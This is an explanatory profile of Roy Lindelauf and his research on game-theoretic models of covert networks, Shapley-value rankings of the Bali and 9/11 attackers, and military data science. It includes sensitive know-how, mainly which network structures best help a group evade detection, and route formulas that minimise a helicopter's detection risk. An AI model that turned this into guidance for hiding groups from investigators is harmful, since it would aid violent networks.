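# Roy Lindelauf: from game-theoretic network analysis to military data science

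## Who is Roy Lindelauf, and what posts has he held?

Roy Lindelauf (born 1976) is a Dutch mathematician who works for the armed forces of the Netherlands. He is professor of data science at the Netherlands Defence Academy, which educates the country's officers, and holds a second chair at Tilburg University. He also heads the Data Science Centre of Excellence, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's hub for data science and AI research. Before holding these posts, he flew Apache attack helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force.

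Lindelauf's career combines kinds of work that different people usually do. As a doctoral student he built mathematical models of covert networks, which are groups, such as terrorist groups, whose members hide their membership and contacts. He later helped set up data science inside a defence ministry, and since 2023 he has also written on the ethics of military AI. He therefore takes part in the debate about how armed forces should use AI while in charge of research on it for one of them. This gives him practical knowledge that few academic ethicists have, but also a professional stake in the debate.

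Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome also depends on what other people decide. A network, in mathematics, is a set of points with lines between some of them; in Lindelauf's work the points are mostly people and the lines are contacts. Data science uses statistics and computing to find patterns in large bodies of data and to make predictions from them. In a ministry magazine, Lindelauf (2022) gave the invented example of a country "X" with several terrorist groups and a NATO mission. An algorithm derives rules from 770 social, political and economic variables gathered over ten years, so that the mission gets a better picture of the groups.

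Most of his published work is closer to the first two terms than to the third. His most common topic is crime and illicit activity, with nine papers, followed by game theory with eight and political conflict with six, according to Rankless' *Roy Lindelauf*, a bibliometric profile.

### Air force, Delft and Tilburg

The earliest date in Roy Lindelauf's career is 6 May 1996. *Roy Lindelauf*, his profile on Tilburg University's research portal, lists this date beside his chair at the defence ministry. He can't have become a professor then, because he was 19 or 20 and ten years away from his master's degrees. The date is most likely when he joined the ministry, though this is an inference from an odd entry.

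Lindelauf trained as an officer pilot and flew Apaches. The dates of his flying are unpublished, but HCSS (the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank) places it before his degrees, so somewhere between 1996 and 2006. In 2006 he finished two master's degrees at Delft University of Technology, one in aerospace engineering, with high honours, and one in applied mathematics. The mathematics mattered more to his later work than the engineering, although he did come back to aircraft. The publications listed in Academic Jobs' *Rate My Professor Roy Lindelauf* include a 2024 literature review on planning a drone's route through hostile territory to meet several aims at once.

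He moved from Delft to Tilburg for a doctorate, which the university awarded on 24 October 2011. His thesis, Lindelauf (2011), *Design and analysis of covert networks, affiliations and projects*, uses game theory to analyze covert networks, such as those of terrorists. Herbert Hamers and Peter Borm supervised it. Some of the research had already been published by then, including a 2009 paper on how secrecy shapes the way covert groups communicate. He wrote the thesis in the school of economics and management, where Tilburg's game theorists work among the econometricians. Leiden University's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Military Purposes*, an announcement for a lecture he gave in December 2023, lists his doctorate as one in econometrics.

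At the Defence Academy, Lindelauf taught and helped write the curriculum. His biography at the think tank HCSS lists bachelor's and master's courses in game theory, network analysis, statistics, data science and intelligence analysis. It doesn't date this teaching, so the decade after his doctorate is the least precisely dated part of his career. In February 2022, the ministry's magazine introduced him as coordinator of the Defence Data Science Centre. He had set up the Data Science Centre of Excellence with the ministry's Chief Information Office and the Academy's Faculty of Military Sciences. In February 2023, he was responsible for a workshop at REAIM, the first international summit on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands hosted.

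### Two chairs and one paymaster

The Netherlands Defence Academy is partly a military school and partly a university. Its academic side, the Faculty of Military Sciences, provides bachelor's and master's degrees for officer training and does the related research, as the then defence minister Hennis-Plasschaert (2015) told parliament in *Oprichting Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA*. The government had earlier decided that these degrees should also count in civilian life. In a 2011 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, it gave two reasons: officers need an academic education to do their job in present conditions, and the armed forces have to compete with ordinary universities for school-leavers. In March 2026 the Faculty became a "network member" of Universities of the Netherlands, the umbrella body of the civilian universities.

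Lindelauf is Professor of Data Science in Military Operations at the Academy, a chair he held by December 2023. An undated HCSS advertisement for a PhD project under his leadership listed him as "Dr.", so he was already directing research there before he became a professor.

The Tilburg chair, in Data Science, Safety and Security, is an endowed chair, which at Tilburg means that an outside organisation sponsors it, not that a rich donor has set up a permanent fund. According to Tilburg University's *Endowed Chairs*, the organisation asks for a chair in a field that the university lacks. If the university expects the subject to enrich its research and attract enough students, a separate Endowed Chairs Foundation prepares the application and the proposal for a candidate, and submits both to the university's Executive Board. The foundation then appoints the professor and oversees the chair,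 in consultation with the outside organisation and the School concerned. A term lasts five years, and the parties can extend it. Tilburg University's *Overview Endowed Chairs* lists sponsors including the chip-machine maker ASML and the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, which sponsors a chair in data science for the courts.

The outside organisation for Lindelauf's chair is SWOON, the Dutch abbreviation for the Foundation for Academic Education and Research of the Netherlands Defence Academy. It is outside only in a formal sense, since it guards the quality of teaching and research at the Faculty of Military Sciences, where Lindelauf has his other chair. When SWOON was founded in 2011, its only subsidy came from the defence ministry. Its income may have broadened since, as Hennis-Plasschaert announced in 2015 that the Faculty would be able to use other national and international grants for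 research through SWOON.

A profile on Academic Jobs, a site where students rate professors, states more explicitly that the Ministry of Defence subsidises the appointment, which it lists as running for five years from 1 June 2023. No Tilburg source confirms the starting date, but the profile is consistent with other evidence. Five years is Tilburg's standard term, SWOON is an arm of the Academy, and Leiden's lecture announcement six months after that date listed him as holding both chairs. If the date is right, the first term runs until mid-2028.

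So the ministry is behind both professorships and runs the centre he leads. Such arrangements have critics. The Dutch student union LSVb and the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel ("Stop Arms Trade") published a "black book" on the militarisation of higher education, *Onderwijs en onderzoek voor oorlogsvoorbereiding. Waar is het vraagteken?* (Könning and Akkerman, 2026). Academics from nine institutions, including Tilburg, signed its foreword. They object that universities and the ministry agree on partnerships without involving the elected councils that normally check a university's board, and that the ethics committees meant to vet such deals are nearly invisible.

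That complaint is about institutions and is hardly evidence against one professor's work. The endowed-chair procedure is at least written down, and Tilburg's foundation formally makes the appointment, but the procedure also gives the sponsor a say in overseeing the chair. None of this shows that anyone steers Lindelauf's conclusions, but his Tilburg title shouldn't count as an independent check on what he argues as a defence official.

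### Where he stands in late 2026

Lindelauf still holds both chairs and still leads the Data Science Centre of Excellence, according to the speaker biography in b2match's *Defence Tech Day 2026*. On 22 and 29 November 2026 he discussed AI, war and Dutch dependence on American technology in a BNR Nieuwsradio podcast. De Cuijper's *De Strateeg* (2026) and *Strategische Vragen* (2026), the write-ups HCSS published on 23 November and 1 December, list him as professor of "Data Science and AI" at the Academy. This differs from the older title of the chair and may be no more than a convenient label for listeners. Tilburg's portal also lists him as an adviser to the Netherlands Aerospace Centre since 16 September 2022, with no end date.

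In December 2023, Lindelauf belonged to Tilburg's Department of Cognitive Science and AI. By the autumn of 2025, when the university advertised for a full professor of cybersecurity, it had a Department of Intelligent Systems and a Department of Computational Cognitive Science, which shared a research centre with the old department's name. The old department appears to have split rather than just changed its name, although the standard text at the foot of the advertisement still mentioned it. Lindelauf's group is now part of Intelligent Systems.

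According to the advertisement, the group is one of five research units in the shared centre and has the same name as his chair. It applies data science and AI to security, with particular attention to ethics and the transparency of algorithms. It already works with the ministries of Defence, Justice, and Infrastructure and Water Management on simulations, on detecting intruders in computer networks, and on cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practising attack and defence. Much of that collaboration goes through the Data Science Centre of Excellence, so Lindelauf is involved on both sides.

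On 1 February 2024 he became an expert member of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an advisory body that the Dutch government launched in 2023. Sources disagree on when his term ends: Tilburg's portal gives 1 June 2026, and Academic Jobs gives June 2027. HCSS, which ran the Commission's secretariat, reports that the Commission concluded its activities in September 2025. However, HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* describes commissioners and experts as actively engaged at the summit in Spain in February 2026, and the Defence Tech Day biography still lists him as an expert member.

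Most likely, the Commission finished its formal work in September 2025, its members continued presenting the results for some months, and the title remained in biographies. The June 2027 date is probably an error, since there would seem to be no commission left for him to belong to. If so, he was a former expert member by December 2026, but no source says this explicitly.

### The people he works with

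His co-authors fall into two groups that hardly overlap, and the division follows the turn in his career from mathematics to military AI.

The game theorists came first:

- **Herbert Hamers**, a Tilburg specialist in game theory and operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation), supervised the thesis and went on writing with him.
- **Peter Borm**, the other supervisor, is a Tilburg mathematician who works on cooperative game theory, the branch concerned with what groups can achieve together and how they should share it.
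- **Bart Husslage** is a mathematician who worked with Hamers, Borm and Lindelauf on ranking the members of terrorist networks.

The defence and AI researchers belong mostly to the period after he took charge of data science at the ministry:

- **Herwin Meerveld** is a serving member of the armed forces with a master's degree in war studies. He works at the Data Science Centre of Excellence and, as a Tilburg University PhD candidate, studies the use of data science in strategic decisions. On their 2024 paper, Meerveld and Lindelauf's *Data Science in Military Decision-Making*, both men have the same double affiliation, to the Academy and to Tilburg.
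- **Marie Postma** has been professor of computational cognitive science at Tilburg since 1 August 2023 and studies human cognition with a view to helping people and AI systems work together, according to Tilburg University's *Dr. Marie Postma appointed Professor of Computational Cognitive Science* (2023). She was one of the leaders, with Lindelauf and the strategist Tim Sweijs, of the PhD project that HCSS advertised, on algorithms for the armed forces that can explain their results.
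- **Eric Postma** is a professor of artificial intelligence at Tilburg.
- **Lonneke Peperkamp** is a professor of military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy.

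## What did his game-theoretic research find about covert networks?

Lindelauf and the Tilburg game theorists developed a theory of how a covert network should organise itself and a method for ranking its members. In the simplest version of the theory, the best network connects everyone either through one central person or directly to each other, depending on how easily outsiders detect a contact. Rings and wheels do better when central members become easier to find. The ranking method combines the pattern of contacts with facts about individuals. For the 2002 Bali bombing, it gave high ranks to two men whom standard methods rank low. The evidence that these results describe real networks is weaker than the mathematics, because it comes from a handful of groups, most of which investigators mapped after an attack.

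### Secrecy against information

Members of a covert network need contacts to coordinate, but every contact can also lead an investigator from one member to the next. This is the secrecy–information trade-off. In *Coöperatieve speltheorie en terroristische netwerken*, Hamers, Husslage and Lindelauf (2019) give a real example of a network that balanced the two badly. In Operation Susannah, an Israeli secret mission in Egypt in the early 1950s, all the agents knew each other, and the Egyptian service dismantled the whole network by following one suspect's contacts. They also describe how the jihadist strategist Abu Musab al-Suri drew a tree-shaped hierarchy on a whiteboard in a camp near Kabul and told recruits not to organise like that. He thought such a structure was too easy to infiltrate and preferred a decentralised network of cells.

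Reliable data on such groups hardly existed, so Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, started from theory instead. They had circulated the model as a working paper in 2008. It scores every possible network on two measures. The measure of information is

I = n(n − 1) / T

where n is the number of members and T is the sum of the distances between them, counting each pair once in each direction. The distance between two members is the smallest number of contacts that a message must pass along. I equals 1 when everyone is in direct contact, and it falls as messages have to travel further.

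The measure of secrecy is the share of the network that can expect to stay hidden after the authorities detect one member. Suppose that they are equally likely to detect any member, and that each of that member's contacts then comes to light with probability p. For a network with m contacts in total,

S = (n² − n − 2pm) / n²

The history of 9/11 shows why p may be well below 1. US intelligence identified Khalid al-Mihdhar while he was travelling before the attack, but not his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it could also have identified.

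The authors used the Nash bargaining solution to resolve the trade-off between S and I. John Nash considered two people who must agree on how to divide something, such as a cake, and set four conditions for a reasonable outcome. Neither person can gain more except at the other's expense. If their positions are identical, they get equal shares. Removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome, and neither does measuring the gains in other units. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the option with the largest product of gains. Here secrecy and information take the place of the two people, so the best network is the one with the largest S × I.

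This is a modelling choice, not a finding about terrorists. The bargaining in the model doesn't represent a real negotiation inside the organisation, and a group in a hurry might care much more about speed. The 2009 article includes an example with unequal priorities, in which the best structures change.

### Why the best structure switches

Take five people. In a star, one of them is in contact with the other four, who have no contact with each other. That makes four contacts and a total distance T of 32, so I = 20/32 = 0.625. In an all-to-all network there are ten contacts, T is 20 and I is 1. The formula for S then gives these results for a low and a high value of p:

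| Probability p | Network | Information (I) | Secrecy (S) | S × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Star | 0.625 | 0.736 | **0.46** |
| 0.2 | All-to-all | 1 | 0.64 | **0.64** |
| 0.8 | Star | 0.625 | 0.544 | **0.34** |
| 0.8 | All-to-all | 1 | 0.16 | **0.16** |

The all-to-all network is best when contacts are hard to detect, and the star is best when they are easy to detect. In a star, everyone is within two steps of everyone else, so an extra contact only shortens the route between one pair from two steps to one. That benefit doesn't depend on how easily contacts are detected, but the loss of secrecy grows as detection gets easier.

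For n people, the star scores (n − 2p)/2n and the all-to-all network scores (n − 1)(1 − p)/n. The scores are equal at p = 1/2 for any n. Lindelauf and his co-authors also proved that no other connected network scores higher than the all-to-all network when p is below one half, or higher than the star when p is above it.

A small change in p around one half changes the optimal network from the densest possible to one of the sparsest, so predicting the shape of a real group requires knowing p, which is very hard to measure from outside. The model also stops after one capture. If the authorities went on to question the members they had just found, a star network could be fully exposed once they reached its centre, which is linked to every other member.

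Hamers and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two solutions is the structure that failed in Egypt and the other is a tree of the kind that al-Suri rejected. Their explanation is that the simple model fits the early phase of an operation, when members are passive and run little risk of detection.

### When central members are easier to find

During an operation, some members become more visible than others. Lindelauf and his co-authors therefore dropped the assumption that all members face equal risk and made a member's chance of detection proportional to his number of contacts plus one. Under this assumption, the person at the centre of a star-shaped network is the most likely to be caught, and his capture exposes everybody.

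In the five-person example, if capturing a member exposes all of that member's contacts, the star scores 0.23 and a simple ring, in which each person knows two others, scores 0.27. The all-to-all network scores zero, since any capture exposes the whole group. For larger groups, Lindelauf and colleagues found that the best structure is either a reinforced ring, with some extra contacts, or a wheel, a ring with a hub. These are closer to the cells al-Suri wanted. When they judged information by the worst case instead of the average, shapes they call windmill wings came close to the optimum.

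*On heterogeneous covert networks* compares the theory with the network of Jemaah Islamiyah, the Indonesian group behind the Bali bombing, and concludes that it explains most aspects of that network. The theory didn't account for some contacts carrying more risk than others, so the chapter extends the model and works out where in a network a single risky contact does the least harm. The fit is encouraging, but the test is weak because it covers only one network, and a theory that yields stars, rings, wheels and all-to-all groups under different assumptions has a good chance of resembling any network it is compared with.

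*Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption*, a 2009 working paper, argues that covert networks are generally not "small worlds", using the Bali network and a heroin distribution network in New York as evidence. Small worlds, which include many ordinary social networks, combine tight clusters of acquaintances with short distances between any two people. The paper also concludes that networks which balance secrecy and information are resilient to the usual tactic of capturing the best-connected people. This can hardly be true of a star network, which becomes disconnected without its centre, so the finding must depend on the flatter structures.

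*One-mode projection analysis and design of covert affiliation networks*, by Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, extended the theory to organisations made up of overlapping cells, which are probably the "affiliations" in the title of Lindelauf's doctoral thesis. He also co-edited *Search Theory* (2013), on the mathematics of searching for people or objects that may be trying to avoid discovery.

Other researchers disagree about whether secrecy makes networks sparse. In *Dark network resilience in a hostile environment*, Everton and Cunningham report that some hold that groups which value secrecy over efficiency have few internal contacts and no strong centre. Others expect a strong centre, because long chains of communication are insecure, and many contacts, because these build solidarity.

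Everton and Cunningham cite the 2009 article for the importance of a centre. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* (van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers, 2022) cites it for sparseness. Both readings are fair, since a star network has a centre and few contacts, but the article also allows for dense networks when p is low.

The data are also inconclusive. The best-known map of the 9/11 network has 163 ties between 69 people, about 7 per cent of the possible number. The network may look sparse only because investigators didn't find all the ties.

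### Ranking the members

A security service can't watch everyone, so it also needs to know which members matter most. The standard centrality measures are based only on who is in contact with whom. Degree is a person's number of contacts, closeness is how few links separate him from everyone else, and betweenness is how often he lies on the shortest route between two others. A bomb-maker who keeps to himself scores low on all three.

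Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage turned to the Shapley value, which is a member's average contribution to a group's worth over every order in which the group could be assembled. In symbols, member i receives

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

where v is the worth of a group. In the simplest connectivity game, which Amer and Giménez introduced in 2004, a group of at least two people is worth 1 if all of them can reach each other through contacts inside the group. Any other group is worth 0.

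In a chain of three people, A–B–C, the members can arrive in six orders. If B arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six, B's arrival connects the group and B gets the credit. If B arrives first, the credit goes to whoever comes next, which is A in one order and C in the other. B's Shapley value is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and A and C get 1/6 each.

*Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks* (2013) replaces the flat value of 1 with one that reflects what an analyst knows, such as a member's financial means or skill at building bombs. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) counts four weighted games in the 2013 article. In one, a connected group is worth the sum of its members' individual weights. For Bali, the 2013 article instead divides the number of contacts in a connected group by the sum of those contacts' weights. If a weight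 stands for how often two people communicate, groups that communicate less often are worth more, which makes sense for people in hiding.

Hamers and colleagues argue that most centrality measures are unsuitable for covert networks because they require too much knowledge of the network. That is a strange argument for the connectivity game, which needs the same map of contacts as the standard measures, and its weighted versions also need personal data. The game's real advantage is that it can use more information when an analyst has it.

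### The Bali bombing

The Bali network contained 17 people, few enough to compute every Shapley value exactly. In *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games*, Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues highlight that Azahari bin Husin, the bomb expert and supposed "brain" of the operation, ranked in the top five by Shapley value, and that the suicide bomber, known as Feri or Isa, ranked third. Both men had ranked rather low by degree, closeness and betweenness.

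Azahari's place is the more persuasive of the two. A suicide bomber is indispensable on the day of an attack, but the organisation may find him easier to replace than its bomb expert, so it isn't obvious that he belongs in third place. No independent list of the important members exists, and the authors judged the ranking by what was known about the attack afterwards.

The personal data raise a similar problem. According to *Math helps to find terrorists*, an article in Tilburg's university magazine Univers, the researchers looked at attendance at meetings and training camps, and at radicalisation, for which suicide testaments were one source. A service trying to prevent an attack would often not have those testaments yet.

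The ranking is also in tension with a 2012 study, *Leaderless covert networks*. The study reports that networks close to the optimum have low variance in game-theoretic centrality, meaning that no member stands out much, and that the Bali network was leaderless in this sense. Yet the 2013 article uses the same attack to identify key players. The two can be reconciled, because the 2012 study also finds that variance rises sharply when some people communicate much more often than others. If so, the leaders in the ranking come largely from the weights, which depend on good intelligence.

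### The 9/11 hijackers

*Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (2014), which Lindelauf co-wrote with Husslage, Borm and others, gives the most detailed results for the 19 hijackers. It first corrects a flaw in the game. Under the old rule, a group lost all its worth if one person without contacts joined it, although a real cell would remain just as dangerous. The new rule gives a disconnected group the worth of its strongest connected part. A connected group's worth is the sum of its members' weights multiplied by the weight of its strongest contact.

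They based the weights on facts in the 9/11 Commission's report, such as attendance at training camps. Mohamed Atta and Ziad Jarrah received a 4, Marwan al-Shehhi and al-Mihdhar a 3, al-Hazmi a 2 and everyone else a 1. The top five were Atta, Jarrah, al-Shehhi, al-Hazmi and Hani Hanjour, which includes all four pilots. The weights partly explain this result, since the two men with the highest weight came first and second. Hanjour, however, had the lowest weight and made the top five, ahead of al-Mihdhar, because of his position in the network.

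Real intelligence has gaps, so the authors tested how far the ranking depends on the details:

- **Contacts:** in 1,000 simulations they added or removed up to four of the 33 contacts. The top five stayed the same in half of the cases, and in another quarter one man dropped out.
- **Individual weights:** in another 1,000 simulations they gave four random hijackers a random weight from 1 to 4. In almost three quarters of the cases only one of the top five changed.
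- **Strength of a contact:** they raised the weight of each contact in turn from 1 to 4. At most one man dropped out in half of the cases, but the rest varied more, and one result was further from the original than a random ranking would be on average.

In that last case they had strengthened the contact between the two lowest-ranked hijackers, Satam Suqami and Wail Alshehri, who jumped into the top five. This happened because the formula multiplies a group's total worth by its strongest contact, so overestimating one friendship can make every group that contains it look four times as dangerous.

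Husslage and colleagues conclude that the measure is robust to small changes in the data, which is fair if those changes are random. Real data on a covert network probably has larger gaps, and they aren't random, because the members most worth finding also have the most reason to hide their contacts.

### Computing the values for larger networks

The hijackers were only part of a network of 69 people, and the full network was hard to analyze because 69 people can be ordered in about 1.7 × 10⁹⁸ ways. Michalak and colleagues proved that computing the Shapley value is "#P-hard" even for the simplest connectivity game, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. They also wrote an algorithm that goes through only the connected groups. It ranked a 36-person version of the 9/11 network in 38 minutes, where a general method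 would have needed weeks, but it was still too slow for all 69 people.

Lindelauf's group turned to sampling. *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value* (van Campen, Hamers and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2018) improved on the existing method of averaging over a random selection of orders. A random selection can easily miss orders that matter, such as those in which a particular person comes last. The new method swaps people around so that everyone occupies every position equally often, which cut the average error by almost 30 per cent. In random test games with 100 players and 5,000 sampled orders, the average error fell from 16 to 11 per cent.

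Ranking all 69 people from 10,000 orders took five minutes, and using 500,000 orders left the same ten people at the top. This time the authors used only the pattern of contacts, without weights, and went back to the plain connectivity game. The result differs a good deal from the 2014 ranking:

| Hijacker | Weight in 2014 | Rank among 19, with weights | Rank among 69, contacts only |
|---|---|---|---|
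| Mohamed Atta | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ziad Jarrah | 4 | 2 | not in top 15 |
| Marwan al-Shehhi | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Nawaf al-Hazmi | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hani Hanjour | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Khalid al-Mihdhar | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Two of the four pilots drop out of the top ten, replaced by people such as Essid Sami Ben Khemais, Al Qaeda's former head of operations in Italy, and Zacarias Moussaoui, who was arrested before the attack. The network, the game and the weights all changed between the two rankings, so the table can't show which change mattered most, but it does show that who counts as a key player depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The top ten in the larger network have nearly equal values, and everyone below them scores at most a tenth as high. The network would probably break into pieces without these ten, but that doesn't mean they made the attack possible.

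Sampling doesn't guarantee accuracy, but van der Zanden and colleagues later computed the exact values for the 69 people in the 9/11 network in 5.3 seconds. Their algorithm relies on low "treewidth", a measure of how far a network departs from a simple branching tree. The 9/11 network has a treewidth of 8. The algorithm wasn't feasible for the 79-person network around the terrorist leader Noordin Top, which has a treewidth of at least 19.

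Flores and colleagues note that the police usually want to neutralise several people at once, and that the highest-ranked individuals don't generally make up the most valuable group. For example, two men who connect the same two cells could both rank high even though their roles partly overlap. They therefore propose a Shapley value for whole groups. Algaba Durán, Prieto García and Saavedra-Nieves (2023), in *Risk analysis sampling methods in terrorist networks based on the Banzhaf value*, use a different value from game theory to find the most dangerous members.

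In *Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value*, Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage later used their method to rank the members of the network behind the Paris attack of November 2015 and the Brussels attack of March 2016. They again made the ranking after the attacks had taken place. A harder test would be to rank a network from the incomplete file that a service held before an attack, then check the ranking against what investigators learned later.

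## What has he done with data science at the Dutch Ministry of Defence?

Lindelauf's most visible result at the ministry is the Data Science Centre of Excellence (DSCE), which does research and helps teach officers. His applied studies from the same years, on intelligence work, privacy and helicopter missions, are mostly surveys, proposals and conceptual models. The Dutch armed forces use AI, at first on a small scale, but there is no public evidence that any of it came from his research.

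### The Data Science Centre of Excellence

Lindelauf and the Faculty of Military Sciences set up the centre with the Chief Information Office, which makes the ministry's policy on IT, cyber security, data science and AI. Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf (2024) describe the centre's two tasks in *Leveraging Data Science for Defence in the Digital Age*, a book chapter on Dutch defence AI. The centre does research on data science and AI for defence, and provides courses on both for the Academy's programmes. Its researchers also advise the services when they revise their doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate.

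The centre's exact founding date isn't public. The "Defence Data Science Centre" that Lindelauf was coordinating by February 2022 was probably the same body or its forerunner. According to IO+'s *MindLabs Tilburg welcomes Defense Academy as a new partner*, he announced in September 2023 that the centre would move into MindLabs, a building in Tilburg that brings together colleges, companies and the university. He wanted it to work "in the middle of society", partly because of the ethical questions AI raises.

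The centre's size isn't public either. The DSCE programme for its first conference names seven people with a post there besides Lindelauf, but it lists only speakers, so the centre may have more staff. Lieutenant Colonel Herwin Meerveld coordinates the centre, Marierose Heineken-van Dooren coordinates its teaching and Andries van Beek is an assistant professor. The other four are doctoral students, whose subjects include decision support and explainable AI, which can show the reasons for its results. The conference was scheduled for 2 March, almost certainly in 2026, because that date fell on a weekend in 2024 and 2025. In one session, participants were to make decisions under time pressure and work out when data models and dashboards help or hinder them.

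The centre's topics have changed somewhat. Lindelauf's HCSS biography lists modelling changing social networks, detecting intruders in computer networks, and predicting where states will act. His b2match biography for a May 2026 event lists drone swarms, AI in cybersecurity, explainable AI, disinformation and decision support. The later list omits network modelling, the topic closest to his doctorate. Both lists name themes rather than projects, so they don't show how far any of the work has progressed.

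### Country "X"

Lindelauf's clearest public picture of what such research could do is the fictional country "X" from his 2022 article in the Dutch Ministry of Defence magazine. The full scenario runs as follows:

1. From the 770 variables on the country, an algorithm derives rules about when a terrorist group will attack a strategically located port.
2. According to one rule, an attack is very likely if the group has lost between zero and four leaders and receives money from other countries. According to another, an attack within three months is unlikely if the group is divided.
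3. A human expert turns the rules into policy options. The mission starts "predictive patrolling" and makes a deepfake video in which the group's leaders appear to say things that set members against each other.
4. Other algorithms screen shipping, using public data, and pick out two suspicious ships on their way to the port.
5. Machine learning gives a suspicion score to the people and businesses active in the port, a network of 70,000, and produces a list of a hundred potential suspects.
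6. Special forces arrest several people, find explosives and prevent a large attack.

Lindelauf said that all the models already existed in academia, but that intelligence services might need some time before they could use them. He also questioned whether anyone should develop and use such capabilities "without any caveats", and pointed to research that builds privacy and transparency into algorithms.

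His claim about the models is credible, at least for the suspicion scores. In 2015, Andrews, Kumar and Spezzano presented SPINN, a model of the illicit trade in nuclear material. It started from a list of sanctioned entities, added open data from LinkedIn and Bloomberg, and scored a network of more than 74,000 members. It also flagged entities that nobody had suspected, including a British company specialising in zinc and other base metals.

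The scenario is less convincing where it moves from prediction to action. Even if attacks may be rarer when a group is divided, creating a division with a fake video might not prevent one. The division and the lull could have a common cause, such as a shortage of money. The suspect list has only one name for every 700 in the network, and the story gives no error rate. If ten of the hundred were plotting an attack, ninety innocent people or businesses would be on a list that special forces act on.

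### Privacy against performance

A year later Lindelauf worked out one of the caveats. *Towards a Data-Driven Military*, a yearbook of the Faculty of Military Sciences edited by Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres (2023), contains three of his applied studies. In one, he and Job Timmermans ask how much an algorithm's performance suffers when it has to protect the privacy of the people in its data. They plot technical solutions on a graph of performance against privacy.

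Removing names from data is not enough to make it anonymous. In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million film ratings with users' identities replaced by random numbers, and researchers soon showed how to identify people anyway. A stronger method, k-anonymity, makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. It fails if everyone in such a group has the same disease, because anyone who knows that a person is in the group also knows the diagnosis.

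Timmermans and Lindelauf pay most attention to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result of an analysis. In the standard definition, an analysis M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results R,

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

The smaller the number ε, the stronger the privacy protection. Suppose an airport uses such an analysis to decide whom to search. If a traveller has a 1 per cent chance of being searched without his travel records in the data, then with ε = 0.1, including them can raise that chance to at most about 1.1 per cent. This protection makes the analysis less accurate, because it has to add random noise to hide each person's influence.

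How much privacy to require is a political choice. Timmermans and Lindelauf represent it as a minimum level, which depends on law, public opinion and an organisation's culture. They argue that the Dutch ministry should normally set its minimum above that of Dutch society, because it may use force on behalf of the state, but that it might go lower when national security is under threat. They put the minimums of China and Russia well below the Dutch one, and call the difference an opportunity cost for the Netherlands.

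The graph shows the choice clearly but has no numbers. The countries' positions are the authors' estimates, so the ministry can't use the study to work out how much performance it gives up or whether the loss would matter in a conflict.

Their one Dutch case also fits the graph badly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre experimented with collecting and analysing data on action groups. After media reports questioned the experiment's legitimacy, a political debate followed and the defence minister shut it down. The dispute seems to have been about whether the army should gather such data at all, so a better value of ε wouldn't have settled it.

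### Too much information

Lindelauf's study with Tess Horlings and Sebastiaan Rietjens helps to explain why intelligence services can't simply adopt the tools of country "X". It applies research on information overload from business administration, psychology and communication science to military intelligence. Overload occurs when people need to process more information than they can. More information makes decisions more accurate up to a point, then less accurate.

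The paper attributes the problem to people, working practices and tools. Services collect data faster than analysts can interpret it, and relevant signals get lost among irrelevant ones. Poor rules for storing and managing data make searching harder. The traditional sequence of planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination may no longer suit a service that already holds huge amounts of data and has to search it for targets. Managers who don't understand statistics add to the problem.

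Algorithms could move the peak of the curve to the right by filtering data, checking sources or suggesting other hypotheses. Horlings, Lindelauf and Rietjens add that most of these uses were not yet operational, and that a tool won't help if analysts don't trust it or if it solves the wrong problem. The advice is sensible, but it comes from existing literature. They didn't measure analysts' overload at any service, so the study doesn't show which cause matters most.

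### Planning a helicopter mission

The third study in Pijpers and colleagues' yearbook is about Lindelauf's first profession. He, Herman Monsuur and Mark Voskuijl describe how crews planned most attack missions at the time. Experienced aviators picked battle positions by hand, load masters calculated weight and balance with simple tools, and planners chose routes by looking at maps. This was slow and error-prone, and it made it hard to adapt when the situation changed.

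The proposed software would work through the same decisions in order: how many helicopters to send and of what type, which weapons and load they carry, where they position themselves and how they get there. It would produce several optimised plans for a human to choose from. The main example is a mission in which helicopters search an area for targets not known in advance and then direct other aircraft to attack them.

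To find a route, the software turns the map into a network, in which the points are places that a helicopter can fly over and the lines are possible legs of the flight. Each leg from i to j has a probability pᵢⱼ that the enemy detects the helicopter. Planners can estimate it by simulation from intelligence about radars and missile sites. The best route from A to B is the one that minimises

the sum, over all legs, of −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) × xᵢⱼ

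where xᵢⱼ is 1 if the route includes the leg and 0 if it doesn't. Further conditions ensure that the legs form one continuous route from A to B.

The logarithm is there because the risks of separate legs don't simply add up. The chance of staying undetected on a whole route is the product of the chances on its legs, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, which standard methods can minimise. Compare a route that has one dangerous leg with a route that has three moderately risky ones:

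| Route | Detection risk per leg | Sum of the risks | Chance of staying undetected | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Three legs | 0.18 | 0.54 | **0.55** | **0.60** |

The formula correctly selects the longer route, on which the helicopter is more likely to get through unseen. Adding up the risks would instead favour the single leg.

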